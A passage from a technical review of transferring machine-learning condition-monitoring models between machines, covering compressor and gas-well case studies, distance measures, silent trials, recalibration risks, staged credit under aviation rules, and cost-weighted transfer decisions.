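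1. Fit a straight line to the compressor's surge margin during its early service.
2. Calculate from the training compressors what fraction of the initial margin was left, on average, at removal.
3. Extend the line until the margin reaches that fraction. The hours flown at that point are the estimated lifetime.
4. Set T to the estimated lifetime and the faster clock to a quarter of it.

Suppose a compressor starts with a margin of 0.30 and loses 0.010 every 1,000 hours, and the training compressors had 60% of their margin left at removal. The line reaches 60% of the starting margin, or 0.18, after 12,000 hours. If noise makes the early loss look like 0.012 per 1,000 hours, the estimate falls to 10,000 hours.

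In the first test, the training data came from two compressors that lasted about 6,900 and 6,300 hours, both on one aircraft. The table gives the average error in flight hours for three other compressors. Two columns show the errors for boosted trees, and the third shows them for a Gaussian process, which also gives a 95% interval for each prediction. The last column shows how often those intervals contained the true value.

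| Target compressor | Lifetime (hours) | Trees, fixed clock | Trees, own clock | Gaussian process, own clock | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,222 | 1,237 | 93.2% |
| Different aircraft, same position | 6,600 | 128 | 245 | 128 | 97.1% |
| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 1,149 | 761 | 94.8% |

With a fixed clock, the model did far better on another aircraft's compressor with a similar lifetime than on a longer-lived compressor from the same aircraft. A compressor's lifetime seems to have mattered more than its aircraft, although three compressors are too few to establish this.

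Zhang and colleagues report a 61% reduction in error for the hardest case, from 1,952 to 761 hours. But that comparison changes both the clock and the type of model, and they did not test the Gaussian process with a fixed clock. When boosted trees are used with both clocks, the reduction is 41%. Even that gain should be interpreted cautiously, because trees given only the fixed clock, with no information about wear, had an average error of 1,150 hours on this compressor, practically the same as the full method's 1,149. The full method did make fewer large errors.

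The errors in hours are also understated. The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, and the researchers converted it to hours by multiplying by the compressor's true lifetime. An airline would have to use the estimated lifetime, which was 21% too high for the first compressor in the table. Using that estimate would have caused an average error of about 1,000 hours over the compressor's life, even if the model had predicted every fraction perfectly.

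Even with coverage close to 95%, a planner can't necessarily rely on the intervals in hours, because they leave out the uncertainty about total lifetime. Each of the three coverage figures also comes from successive readings of a single compressor, so they amount to three examples.

### Eighteen compressors, each left out in turn

A leave-one-unit-out test on 18 compressors provides stronger evidence. Each model was fitted to 17 compressors and tested on the remaining one, and the fixed clock used the average lifetime of those 17. The boosted trees' average error fell from 1,276 hours with the fixed clock to 426 hours with individual clocks, a reduction of 67%. The Gaussian process had an average error of 412 hours.

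The errors varied widely between compressors. The Gaussian process was off by less than 200 hours on nine compressors, but by 877 to 1,283 hours on four. On two of those four, both models with individual clocks did worse than the trees with the fixed clock. Zhang and colleagues attribute three of the four large errors to early records in which changing flight conditions hid the decline in surge margin, so the straight line gave a poor estimate of lifetime. If the 18 compressors were a random sample, then by the rank argument there would be about a 95% chance that the error on a 19th would be no more than 1,283 hours.

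It is impossible to judge whether the 18 compressors are a random sample, because the paper omits the fleet's size, the aircraft type and the exact installation positions under a confidentiality agreement. All 18 have complete records that ended in planned removals. The sample excludes compressors still in service, which may include the longest-lived. Maintenance staff decide when to make planned removals, so the model is partly fitted to their decisions, and they may replace a compressor well before it would have failed.

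### Gas wells in three regions

The loss from transfer can be small for gas wells. *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (Abraha and Lucet, 2026) used data from more than 35,000 wells in British Columbia, Alberta and Pennsylvania. The models received the first fifth of a well's production history, typically about two years, and forecast the rest. Operators need such forecasts to decide when to close a well. No test well appeared in the training data, so even the local models were tested on wells they had not been fitted to.

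The table gives mean squared errors on Pennsylvania wells for PatchTST and iTransformer, the two standard forecasters also used on the milling machines.

| Wells used for training | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0.0093 | 0.0097 |
| British Columbia | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |
| Alberta | 0.0100 | 0.0107 |
| British Columbia and Alberta | 0.0096 | 0.0097 |

Moving PatchTST from gas wells in British Columbia to wells in Pennsylvania raised its error by about 5%. On a scale where each well's production runs from 0 to 1, the typical miss grew from 0.096 to 0.099. Combining data from two regions made the transferred models slightly better, whereas pooling data from turbines on a single wind farm did not. PatchTST forecast production in Alberta equally well with and without training data from Alberta.

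A well's own early history was much less useful than other wells' complete histories. The industry's usual decline curve, fitted to the first fifth of each Pennsylvania well's history, had an error of 0.052. Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt, general pretrained models used without further training, had larger errors of 0.092 and 0.133.

Abraha and Lucet also pretrained PatchTST on other British Columbia wells and fine-tuned it on individual rock formations. For a formation with 51 wells, this cut the error by 53% compared with training on that formation alone. The reduction was 9% with 1,390 wells and 2% with 5,819. The smallest formation had only 11 test wells, but the pattern agrees with Jonas and Meyer's finding that data from elsewhere help less as the target gains more data of its own.

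How much accuracy a transferred model appears to lose depends on how well researchers train the local model it is compared with. In an earlier comparison, Abraha and Lucet trained the local Pennsylvania forecasters for at most 20 passes through the data, and their errors were 0.0106 and 0.0104. A third model, which Abraha and Lucet designed and trained in the other two regions, had errors of 0.0099 and 0.0100, so transfer seemed to beat local training. The advantage disappeared when they allowed the local forecasters up to 200 passes.

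### Why the wells transfer so well

The way the researchers prepared the data partly explains this. They rescaled each well's entire producing life to 100 points and its output to a range from 0 at its lowest to 1 at its highest. This removes differences in size and lifetime before the data reach the model, so a large well that produces for 20 years and a small one that produces for eight become curves of the same length and height.

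An operator with a two-year-old well cannot apply this scaling, because it requires the well's total lifetime and lowest output. In 81% to 89% of the test wells, the lowest output fell in the period being forecast. If an operator assumed that the first 27 months of a 270-month well were a fifth of its life, the forecast would end production after 135 months, half the true lifetime. Zhang and colleagues had to solve the same problem of scale for compressors. The 5% loss therefore applies to the shape of the decline, not to the volume of gas in a given month or the date of closure.

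The shape probably transfers because wells decline in similar ways. A standard three-parameter formula approximately describes many of them, and scaling removes much of the variation in those parameters. Target torque transferred between the helicopter engines for a similar reason. The British Columbia models were also trained on about 13,000 wells, while the first compressor models were trained on two compressors. With so many wells, a new one is likely to resemble some in the training data. Conversely, *TARD* (2025) reports that methods that borrow data from a fleet fail when the fleet contains no similar unit.

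Scaling cannot account for equipment that the source units lacked. *Soft Sensor for Bottom-Hole Pressure Estimation in Petroleum Wells* (2026) moved a pressure model to a second oil field, where some wells used gas lift, which injects gas to help bring the oil to the surface. No wells in the first field's data used gas lift, so the model needed it as a new input and had to be fine-tuned on 15,269 samples from the second field.

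## Predicting from operating data alone whether a model will transfer

An engineer could have foreseen trouble with gas lift, because none of the source wells used it. Most differences between machines are harder to spot. Until outcomes from the target unit are available, the operator has only the model, the source unit's records and the target's operating data, such as loads, speeds and outside temperatures. Researchers have proposed several ways to predict from these whether a transfer will work. Operating data alone cannot reveal a conditional shift, so these methods are useful only if machines that run under different conditions also tend to respond differently.

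### Measuring the distance between two units

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares one signal at a time. If F_S(x) is the share of source readings at or below x, and F_T(x) is the same share for the target, then

KS = the largest value of |F_S(x) − F_T(x)|.

Chokhachian and colleagues chose their source turbines with this measure.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single signal, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves,

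W = ∫ |F_S(x) − F_T(x)| dx,

and has the same unit as the signal.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two readings are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical readings and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t),

where s and s′ are source readings and t and t′ are target readings. Engineers often set σ to the median distance between readings.

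Suppose a source unit logged loads of 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and a target logged 40, 60, 80 and 100%. The three loads they share cancel out of the MMD formula. With σ = 20, this leaves

MMD² = [k(20, 20) + k(100, 100) − 2k(20, 100)] / 16 = (1 + 1 − 0.0007) / 16 = 0.125.

The table compares this target with another that differs from the source only in its highest reading.

| Target loads | KS | Wasserstein | MMD² |
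|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 80, 100% | 0.25 | 20 points | 0.125 |
| 20, 40, 60, 100% | 0.25 | 5 points | 0.049 |

KS is the same for both targets because it depends only on the largest gap between the cumulative distribution curves. MMD also depends on the kernel width σ, and doubling σ from 20 to 40 would lower the second target's MMD² from 0.049 to 0.015. MMD values from studies that use different kernels are therefore not comparable.

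Wasserstein distance needs far more data when it compares many signals together. According to *Solving the Cold Start Problem on One's Own as an End User* (2025), the number of readings needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε^d for d signals, compared with 1/ε² for MMD. With ten signals, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many readings, compared with four times as many for MMD. *F2GAN* (2025), which compares real and artificial fault data from small power grids, calculates all three measures for each signal and averages the results. This needs less data but misses changes in how the signals vary together.

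A statistically significant distance between two units' data may also be too small to matter. With 50,000 independent readings from each unit, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test at the standard 5% level flags any distance above about 0.009.

### Operating points outside the source range

A more direct check is to count how many of the target's readings fall outside the range of the source data. This would have flagged the floating-turbine tower on which the models did worst.

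Checking each signal separately can miss unfamiliar combinations. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how signals vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ holds the source averages and Σ the source variances and covariances. Suppose wind speed and power have a correlation of 0.9 on the source unit. A reading with both signals 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.5. If wind speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and power 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is unusual on its own.

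That second reading might come from curtailment or from a fault. The engineer can avoid confusing an unfamiliar condition with damage by checking only inputs that a fault doesn't change, such as weather and operators' commands. Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the source readings form a single cloud. If the source machine is always either idle or at full power, a reading at half power lies close to the average, even though the source has no data there. Counting the source readings taken under similar conditions avoids this problem.

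### Whether distance predicts harm

In *Balancing Performance and Fairness in Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Niyonkuru, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on data from diesel generators at telecom sites in one area of Cameroon and tested them in others. They measured how much the data differed between areas using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For models trained in Banyo, MMD was about 0.02 to 0.04 in similar areas such as Garoua 1, where accuracy was 0.89. In Makary, MMD rose to 0.14, but accuracy fell only to 0.87. Models trained in Makary were more accurate at an MMD of 0.14 (0.85) than at an MMD of 0.04 (0.72).

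The small drop from Banyo to Makary has limited relevance to other machines. The researchers labelled the anomalies by applying rules to the recorded data, such as a running time of more than 24 hours a day. Most of these rules were the same everywhere, which left little room for a conditional shift. About 85% of readings were normal, so a model that never reported an anomaly would also have been about 85% accurate overall.

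Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, simulated a power grid with eight relays, devices that measure current and voltage at one point and respond to faults. They trained a fault detector at each relay and tested it at the other seven without changing its threshold. Moving the detectors barely changed the average F1 score, from 0.730 to 0.734, but the false-positive rate rose from 8.8% to 34.1% and the share of missed faults fell from 39.9% to 31.8%.

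They then measured the distance (MMD²) between the detector's internal features at the two relays, using only fault-free recordings. Across the 56 transfers, this distance had a correlation of −0.38 with the false-positive rate, so larger distances tended to go with fewer false alarms. The rank correlation was only −0.19, and the analysis used a single training run, so the result is no reason to prefer distant sources. But it does suggest that a small distance is poor evidence that a transfer is safe.

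The direction of transfer also mattered. Detectors trained at the relays around one junction had a false-positive rate of 67% at relays elsewhere, while detectors trained elsewhere had a rate of 36% at the relays around that junction. KS, Wasserstein distance and MMD on the raw readings are the same in both directions, so they cannot predict such a difference.

In 360 simulated transfers of damage classifiers between structures, Poole and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of −0.14 with MMD and 0.04 with the proxy A-distance. The proxy A-distance estimates the D term in the error bound and equals 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier that separates source from target readings. A version of MMD that also compared readings within each damage class had a correlation of −0.91 with accuracy, but calculating it requires labelled damage data from the target, which an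 operator screening a transfer doesn't have.

Even if the target's temperatures are available, comparing their overall distribution with the source's can miss differences in how the two machines respond to load. Suppose one bearing runs at 50 °C under low load and 60 °C under high load, and another does the reverse. If both loads are equally common, the two sets of temperatures are identical and their Wasserstein distance is zero, but at each load the bearings differ by 10 °C. *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations with a reversed relationship, where the overall distance was small but the average distance under matching conditions was large.

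### Transferability measures

Other measures also take the model into account. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, compared 23 measures in more than 42,000 experiments on 16 data sets. Six of the measures were based on distances between data sets. All the tasks were image classification, so the results may not carry over to machine monitoring. The researchers fine-tuned the models on labelled target data before scoring them, so they did not test zero-shot transfer.

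None of the 23 measures was reliable in every setting. LogME and H-score were best at predicting final accuracy when only the type of image changed, but were ineffective when only the task's complexity changed. Distance measures often correlated negatively with final accuracy, though they were better at predicting how much a pretrained model would improve on one trained from scratch. An operator needs to know which of these outcomes a measure is meant to predict, because a transfer can bring a large improvement and still leave the model too inaccurate to use.

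Sorkhei and colleagues prefer a simple nearest-neighbour test:

1. Run the pretrained network on labelled target images and record its internal features.
2. Divide the images into groups of 80% and 20%.
3. Classify each image in the smaller group by the labels of the 200 images in the larger group with the most similar features.
4. Use the resulting accuracy as the transferability score.

Fine-tuning is likely to work if the network's features already separate the target's classes. The degree of separation was the only measure whose average correlation with performance stayed positive in every type of experiment. But calculating it requires labelled target data, as most of the other measures do, so it can help an operator choose between models only after some outcomes are known.

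In their survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which measure of transferability is most reliable, and noted that small changes in an experiment can alter the ranking. There is less evidence on time series. *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025) reports that dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two series after stretching them in time, did not capture how useful one data set was for forecasting another. *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes model selection that works for new models and data sets as an open challenge.

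### Estimating error from confidence or disagreement

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest probability is its confidence. If these probabilities are accurate, average confidence equals expected accuracy, so a model with an average confidence of 90% should be wrong about 10% of the time. On a new unit, however, the model can give high probabilities to wrong answers.

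*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared average confidence with an estimate that uses the mix of classes in the training data as a reference. The second estimate was less affected as the mix of predicted classes moved away from the training mix, and most of its errors were below 0.1. But that reference could mislead an operator if faults were much more common in the training data than on the monitored machines.

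Another method trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. It suits forecasts of temperature or power, which have no class probabilities. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) moved a group of five models from one fusion machine to another. The models disagreed more on cases farther from the training average, measured by Mahalanobis distance, with a rank correlation of 0.73. On the test set, the average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases where the models disagreed least and 18.3 in the quarter where they disagreed most.

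Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose five models fitted to the same source bearing agree to within 0.2 °C. On a target bearing that runs 3 °C hotter, they will still agree, and all five will be wrong by about 3 °C.

In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) tested both warning signs on vibration data. They trained three classifiers on recordings at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute, averaged their probabilities and tested the combined classifier on recordings at 1,000. Its accuracy was 40.6%, while always answering "healthy" would have scored 50.0%. Each recording segment covered about a third of a shaft revolution or less, which may have made the task unusually hard.

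Uncertainty partly indicated which predictions were wrong. The researchers measured it by entropy, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out. The error rate was 74.6% in the less certain half of the predictions and 44.2% in the more certain half, so an operator who accepted only the more certain half would still have acted on many wrong answers. Even when entropy was low and all three classifiers agreed, they were wrong 28.2% of the time. Across tenths of the data ordered by entropy, the error rate rose from 15.5% in the most certain tenth to 84.5% in the fifth, then fell to between 71% and 78%.

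These signals are also weaker for forecasts further ahead. In forecasts of a moving block, *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and error one step ahead, but only about 0.2 at 11 to 15 steps, even on familiar data. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) found that models were more uncertain on average about types of fault left out of training, but how well this uncertainty identified the unfamiliar cases depended on which fault the researchers left out.

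### Different conditions or a faulty record

Importance weighting can also estimate a model's error on the target unit from its known errors on the source unit. The estimate assumes that the target's readings are accurate, but low recorded wind speeds may come from a badly calibrated sensor rather than a calm site.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, created a similar ambiguity with data from a music-streaming service and a model that predicted which customers would cancel. One test increased the share of less active users. Another set half of the activity records to zero, as a failed data transfer might. They then estimated the model's F1 score without the new outcomes. The table shows the average error of each estimate. Optimal transport matches new records to similar old ones and assumes that the outcomes have not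 changed.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, the method did worse than assuming no change. Neither helped when both changes occurred. The input data could not show which method to use, but information about the data system could. For a turbine, that means checking the sensor's calibration, units and maintenance record before calculating any weights.

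There is less evidence for models that predict a quantity. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) tested a new weighting method on house prices. The method detected 88.9% of shifts, while the only comparable method detected none. These results don't show how well such a method would estimate errors in a bearing-temperature forecast.

### Choosing features by physical knowledge

Engineers can also lower the risk of a bad transfer by using only measurements that should respond to damage in the same way on both machines. Poole and colleagues did this with natural frequencies, the rates at which a structure tends to vibrate. Each frequency has a mode shape, the structure's pattern of movement at that rate. Damage changes a frequency most when it weakens a part that bends strongly in that pattern. If two healthy structures have similar mode shapes, damage in the same place should affect the matching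 frequencies similarly.

The modal assurance criterion (MAC) compares two mode shapes, a and b:

MAC = (aᵀb)² / [(aᵀa)(bᵀb)].

The MAC ranges from 0 for unrelated shapes to 1 for identical ones. With three sensors, a source pattern of (1, 2, 3) scores 0.96 against (1, 2, 2) and 0 against (3, 0, −1). In the 360 simulated transfers, the average MAC had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, although it used only data from undamaged structures.

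Poole and colleagues then searched for the set of frequencies that best combined accuracy on the source with a high MAC. They tested the method on 342 of the simulated transfers. A classifier moved without adjustment was 10% accurate, no better than guessing among the ten possible answers. Matching the average and spread of the healthy readings raised accuracy to 45%, and keeping only the seven selected frequencies raised it to 58%. Two more complex domain adaptation methods, applied to all ten frequencies, also reached 45%.

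The researchers also moved classifiers between a metal and a composite helicopter blade. Selecting features raised accuracy from 71% to 85% in one direction and from 58% to 89% in the other. Adding domain adaptation brought both to 100%, but that step used unlabelled recordings of the damaged target blade, which an operator would not have in advance. The test was small, with only 65 recordings per blade. It also favoured transfer, because the researchers simulated damage by attaching small masses at matching positions on the two blades, whereas real cracks behave differently in metal and carbon fibre.

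For a bearing-temperature model, the equivalent of comparing mode shapes would be checking whether the two machines have the same cooling system, lubricant and sensor position, since each affects how temperature responds to load.

### Grounds for rejecting a transfer

Screening can justify rejecting a transfer when the target has equipment the source lacked, records a signal in a unit the engineer cannot convert, or spends much of its time in conditions the source never ran in. If only some conditions are unfamiliar, the operator can switch the model off in those and use it in the rest. A large distance between the source and target data is a weaker reason to reject on its own, since accuracy fell only slightly at Makary despite such a distance.

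Passing these checks does not guarantee that a model will transfer. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues trained at 600 and 1,000 revolutions per minute and tested at 800, which is within the training range, but accuracy was 27.1%. Accuracy had been higher, at 40.6%, in a separate test at 1,000 revolutions per minute, where that speed was outside the training range.

Healthy readings from the target can help limit false alarms but not missed faults. Wang and colleagues moved a fault detector between two types of bearing on one test rig and derived an upper limit on false alarms for the healthy target readings used to adapt the model. They explain that missed faults cannot be limited in this way without fault data from the target.

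## Testing a model on the new machine and weighing the cost of its errors

If nothing rules out a transfer in advance, the operator can test the model on the target unit. A measurement follows each forecast within minutes or hours, so a few weeks of operation show how large the errors are and how often the model would raise an alarm on a healthy machine. But the operator discovers a missed fault only when a part breaks or somebody opens the machine, which may take years.

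Many helicopters carry vibration sensors to detect damage in rotors and gearboxes, and the rules for these helicopters show how large this imbalance can be. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *CAP 753* (2018), sets a target of no more than one alert leading to maintenance work per 50 flight hours. *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recommends at least 5,000 flight hours of service experience for a new monitoring function. At the *CAP 753* limit, 5,000 hours would produce 100 such alerts, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Faults are much rarer. EASA lets a manufacturer treat the early damage behind a hazardous failure as unlikely if it occurs at most once in 10,000 flight hours. At that rate, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 hours would contain no case.

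The imbalance also pushes thresholds upwards, because crews complain about false alarms but not about faults that go undetected. For the source bearing in the earlier example, raising the threshold from 4.5 to 6 °C cuts the share of readings above it from 0.135% to 0.003% when the bearing is healthy, and from 50% to 16% during a 4.5 °C fault. The CAA warns against raising thresholds so far that the system misses developing failures. It sets a minimum detection rate of about 70% of the failure modes on the monitored components, the rate that a mid-1990s review found such systems could achieve.

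### Running the model silently

The safest way to start is to run the model alongside the existing monitoring system, which continues to protect the machine, and log the model's alarms without sending them to the maintenance crew. If technicians replaced a bearing after every alarm, nobody could tell whether it would have failed. Somebody still has to read the log and be free to stop the trial if a warning looks serious.

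The log should include residuals as well as alarms. On the bearing that ran 3 °C cooler than the source, the model raised almost no false alarms, so counting alarms alone would have made the transfer look perfect. An average residual of −3 °C would have revealed the problem within days.

A trial should cover every season and load range in which the operator plans to use the model. The model that Zgraggen and colleagues fitted to three winter months could have passed a trial that ended in spring. The operator can check coverage by dividing operation into, say, five load ranges and four temperature ranges, and counting days rather than readings in each of the 20 combinations. The model can be left switched off in any combination the trial did not cover.

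EASA recommends that the 5,000 flight hours come from at least eight helicopters, two operators and two calendar years. It also tells manufacturers to consider whether the data represent the full range of operations, environments and ageing.

### Recalibrating, and retesting on later data

If the trial shows a steady offset, the operator can subtract it and test again, but the second test needs later data, because subtracting a period's average residual makes the average for that period exactly zero whether or not the offset is stable. For example, an operator might estimate the offset from January and February data, keep it fixed, and test the model from March to December. If the model fails and an engineer adjusts it again, the next test needs newer readings, because the March to December data have now been used for tuning.

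The offset may also come from a fault that is already developing. Suppose a fault adds 3 °C to a bearing's temperature when the trial starts, and the operator subtracts it as a harmless difference. When the fault adds 7.5 °C, only half the readings exceed the threshold, compared with 98% if the operator had not subtracted the offset.

Continuous recalibration can be worse because it can hide a slow fault. If a system subtracts the average residual of the last 30 days, and a fault heats the bearing by 0.1 °C a day, the correction lags the fault by about 15 days. The corrected residual therefore settles at about 1.5 °C, even though the bearing is 10 °C too hot after 100 days.

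Hughes, Poole and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the value of information transfer in population-based SHM*, discuss this risk for structural health monitoring (SHM), which looks for damage in bridges, aircraft and other structures. They align the healthy data of two structures by matching the average and spread. They consider it reasonable to assume a structure is healthy when monitoring begins, but note that this may not hold if the monitoring system is added to an older structure.

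The residuals alone cannot show whether an offset is harmless, so the operator needs other evidence, such as an inspection, an oil sample or a vibration measurement, before subtracting it. Limiting the size of the correction also helps. If healthy units in a fleet usually differ by 1 or 2 °C, an offset of 5 °C is a reason to inspect the bearing before correcting for it. A record of the uncorrected residuals lets engineers see whether small corrections have added up to a large one.

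### Replaying and injecting faults

The operator can test whether the model would detect a fault by taking the temperature rise recorded during a fault on another unit and adding it to the target's healthy readings. The operator can also add an artificial fault, such as a rise of 0.1 °C a day, and count the days until the alarm. By repeating this in different months and at different loads, the operator can find the smallest fault the model reliably detects.

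The artificial fault should be added to the raw sensor readings, before any averaging, normalisation or offset correction, so that these steps affect it as they would real damage. Such an injection test would reveal the 30-day correction that levels off at 1.5 °C.

The result also depends on which signals the engineers change. Suppose a fault heats a bearing by 5 °C and the component next to it by 2 °C, and the model uses that component's temperature to forecast the bearing's. If the forecast rises by 0.6 °C for each degree the component warms, the residual grows by only 3.8 °C. Injecting 5 °C into the bearing's signal alone would overstate the model's sensitivity. With hundreds of injections, engineers can measure precisely how the model responds to one fault pattern, but they get no evidence about patterns they did not think of.

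Physical tests avoid some of these assumptions. Dempsey and Brandon, of NASA and the US Army, define a seeded fault test as running a component with a known fault, under conditions comparable to those on the aircraft, while collecting monitoring data. They discuss combining such tests with faults the system detected in service. The CAA expects these tests for components deep inside a gearbox, where other vibrations make the signal harder to read.

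If monitoring is to replace other safety checks, EASA suggests that the manufacturer plan for seven tests or service cases when the failure is potentially catastrophic and complex to monitor. The number falls to two for a less severe failure with simple monitoring and a wide margin. This is weak statistical evidence, since by the zero-failure bound even seven detections out of seven are compatible with a miss rate of 35%. EASA relies more on engineering knowledge, requiring the manufacturer to explain how the damage progresses and to show adequate detection in the worst foreseeable case.

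The demonstration also covers timing. Under EASA's standard, the shortest expected time from clearly detectable damage to failure should be at least three times the longest interval between data reviews. If a gear could fail 60 flight hours after the damage becomes clearly detectable, somebody has to review the data at least every 20 hours. If each review had an independent 80% chance of catching the damage, three would catch 99.2% of cases. But a lasting difference between machines affects every review in the same way, so an offset that hides the damage in the first two reviews will probably hide it in the third.

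### Granting authority in stages

An operator does not have to choose between ignoring a model and trusting it completely. The stages below are one possible sequence.

| Stage | What the operator lets the model decide | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | Existing alarms and all inspections |
| Advisory | An alarm prompts an engineer to review the data | Existing alarms and all inspections |
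| Extra inspections | An alarm is enough to order an inspection | All scheduled inspections |
| Longer intervals | A lack of alarms postpones a scheduled inspection | Less frequent inspections |
| Sole basis | A lack of alarms replaces scheduled inspections | Fixed safety limits and a fallback |

Up to and including the stage of extra inspections, the operator acts only on alarms, so a poor model wastes time but removes no protection. From the stage of longer intervals onwards, the operator also relies on the lack of an alarm, so a missed fault can do harm that the old schedule would have prevented. Good results on a healthy machine can therefore justify the first three stages, but the last two need evidence that the model detects faults.

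Aviation regulators use the word "credit" when monitoring takes over part of a safety task. One example in EASA's rules is lengthening an inspection interval from 10 to 100 flight hours. A manufacturer that still needs service data can start with partial credit, backed by safety factors, or with none. Full credit then typically needs a separate approval. *AC 43 218*, an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes systems whose data can be the sole source for deciding whether part of an aircraft is safe to operate.

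Operators need a fallback because sensors fail and data go missing. EASA tells manufacturers seeking credit to consider specifying another way to monitor the part when the system is unavailable. The CAA allows at most 25 hours without a successful download and assessment of the main vibration indicators. An operator using a transferred model can use the same fallback whenever the machine enters conditions that the trial did not cover.

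### Watching for rising error after release

A model that passed its trial can become inaccurate when a sensor drifts, the control software changes or the machine ages. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every month is a poor way to watch for this. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

Sequential tests allow the operator to check as often as necessary. Suppose one false alarm a month across the fleet is acceptable and three are not. The operator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each month by the probability of that month's count at a rate of three, divided by its probability at a rate of one. If alarms occur independently, the multiplier for k alarms is

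3ᵏ / e² ≈ 3ᵏ / 7.39.

A month with one alarm multiplies the score by 0.41, and a month with three multiplies it by 3.65. After three months with three alarms each, the score is about 49. If the true rate is one alarm a month or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the operator keeps checking.

After a long quiet period, however, this test reacts slowly. A year with one alarm a month leaves the score near 0.00002, and if the rate then rose to three a month, the score would take almost 11 months to reach 20. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the test into a CUSUM. At three alarms a month, the score then reaches 20 in about two or three months. The 5% guarantee no longer holds, but false signals occur on average no more than once in 20 months. Alarms on real machines tend to come in bursts, so the operator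 should count each burst as one alarm.

A similar test can track forecast errors, but it cannot identify their cause. If errors rise on all 40 turbines in the same week, a software update or a data problem is more likely than 40 simultaneous faults. If they rise on only one turbine, operators should inspect it before recalibrating the model.

EASA suggests reviewing performance figures every 1,000 flight hours. When someone finds damage that the system should have detected but missed, EASA's rules require the manufacturer to investigate the monitoring data and, if necessary, change the alert criteria. The CAA requires operators to report the parts they remove after a failure linked to an alert, along with the monitoring data. Operators who examine parts after routine replacement can learn about missed damage without waiting for a breakdown.

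### The expected value of a transfer

A year-long trial is too slow a way to choose among several source units. Hughes, Poole and colleagues (2023), in *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM*, propose estimating in advance what each transfer would be worth. They define the expected value of information transfer as

EVIT(T) = EU(Q | T) − EU(Q | T₀).

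T is a choice of source unit and transfer method, and T₀ means no transfer. Q is the quality of the predictions, such as the shares of correct answers, false alarms and missed faults. EU is expected utility, the average value of the possible qualities to the operator, weighted by their probabilities. If the EVIT is negative, the operator should not make the transfer. The best candidate has the highest EVIT after subtracting the cost of carrying out the transfer.

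Weighing errors by their cost changes what counts as negative transfer, because a model that makes more errors can be worth more to the operator if it makes fewer of the expensive ones.

Calculating EVIT requires the quality of the predictions on the target, which nobody knows in advance. The framework estimates it from the similarity between the machines:

1. Take several units with known outcomes. Treat each in turn as a target by hiding its outcomes, and transfer a model to it from each of the others.
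2. Record how similar each pair is and how good the predictions were.
3. Fit a model that predicts quality, with its uncertainty, from similarity.
4. Measure how similar the new target is to each possible source, predict the quality and convert it into costs.

With N units, the first step produces N(N − 1) transfers. The method cannot work with a single source unit, and Hughes and colleagues leave that case to future work. Even when there are many transfers, there are few separate machines, and one unusual machine affects every transfer to and from it.

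Hughes and colleagues simulated 20 structures, each a chain of ten masses and springs, which gave 380 transfers. They scored a correct prediction as 5, a false alarm as −10 and missed damage as −50. EVIT rose with similarity, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and was negative below 0.76.

### Eight model aircraft

In *Quantifying the value of positive transfer*, Hughes, Delo and colleagues (2024) applied the framework to eight laboratory aircraft models with wingspans of 1 or 2 metres, made of different materials. Some had winglets, and one had masses representing engines. The researchers simulated damage by attaching masses to a wing, the tailplane or the fuselage. A classifier used the first two natural frequencies to decide whether an aircraft was undamaged or damaged in one of these three places. Before each of the 56 transfers, the researchers aligned the data from the two undamaged aircraft.

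They valued a correct answer at 5, a false alarm at −10, missed damage at −50 and damage reported in the wrong place at −5. For 200 observations, EVIT was positive at every level of similarity. The transferred classifiers rarely missed damage but sometimes reported it in the wrong place.

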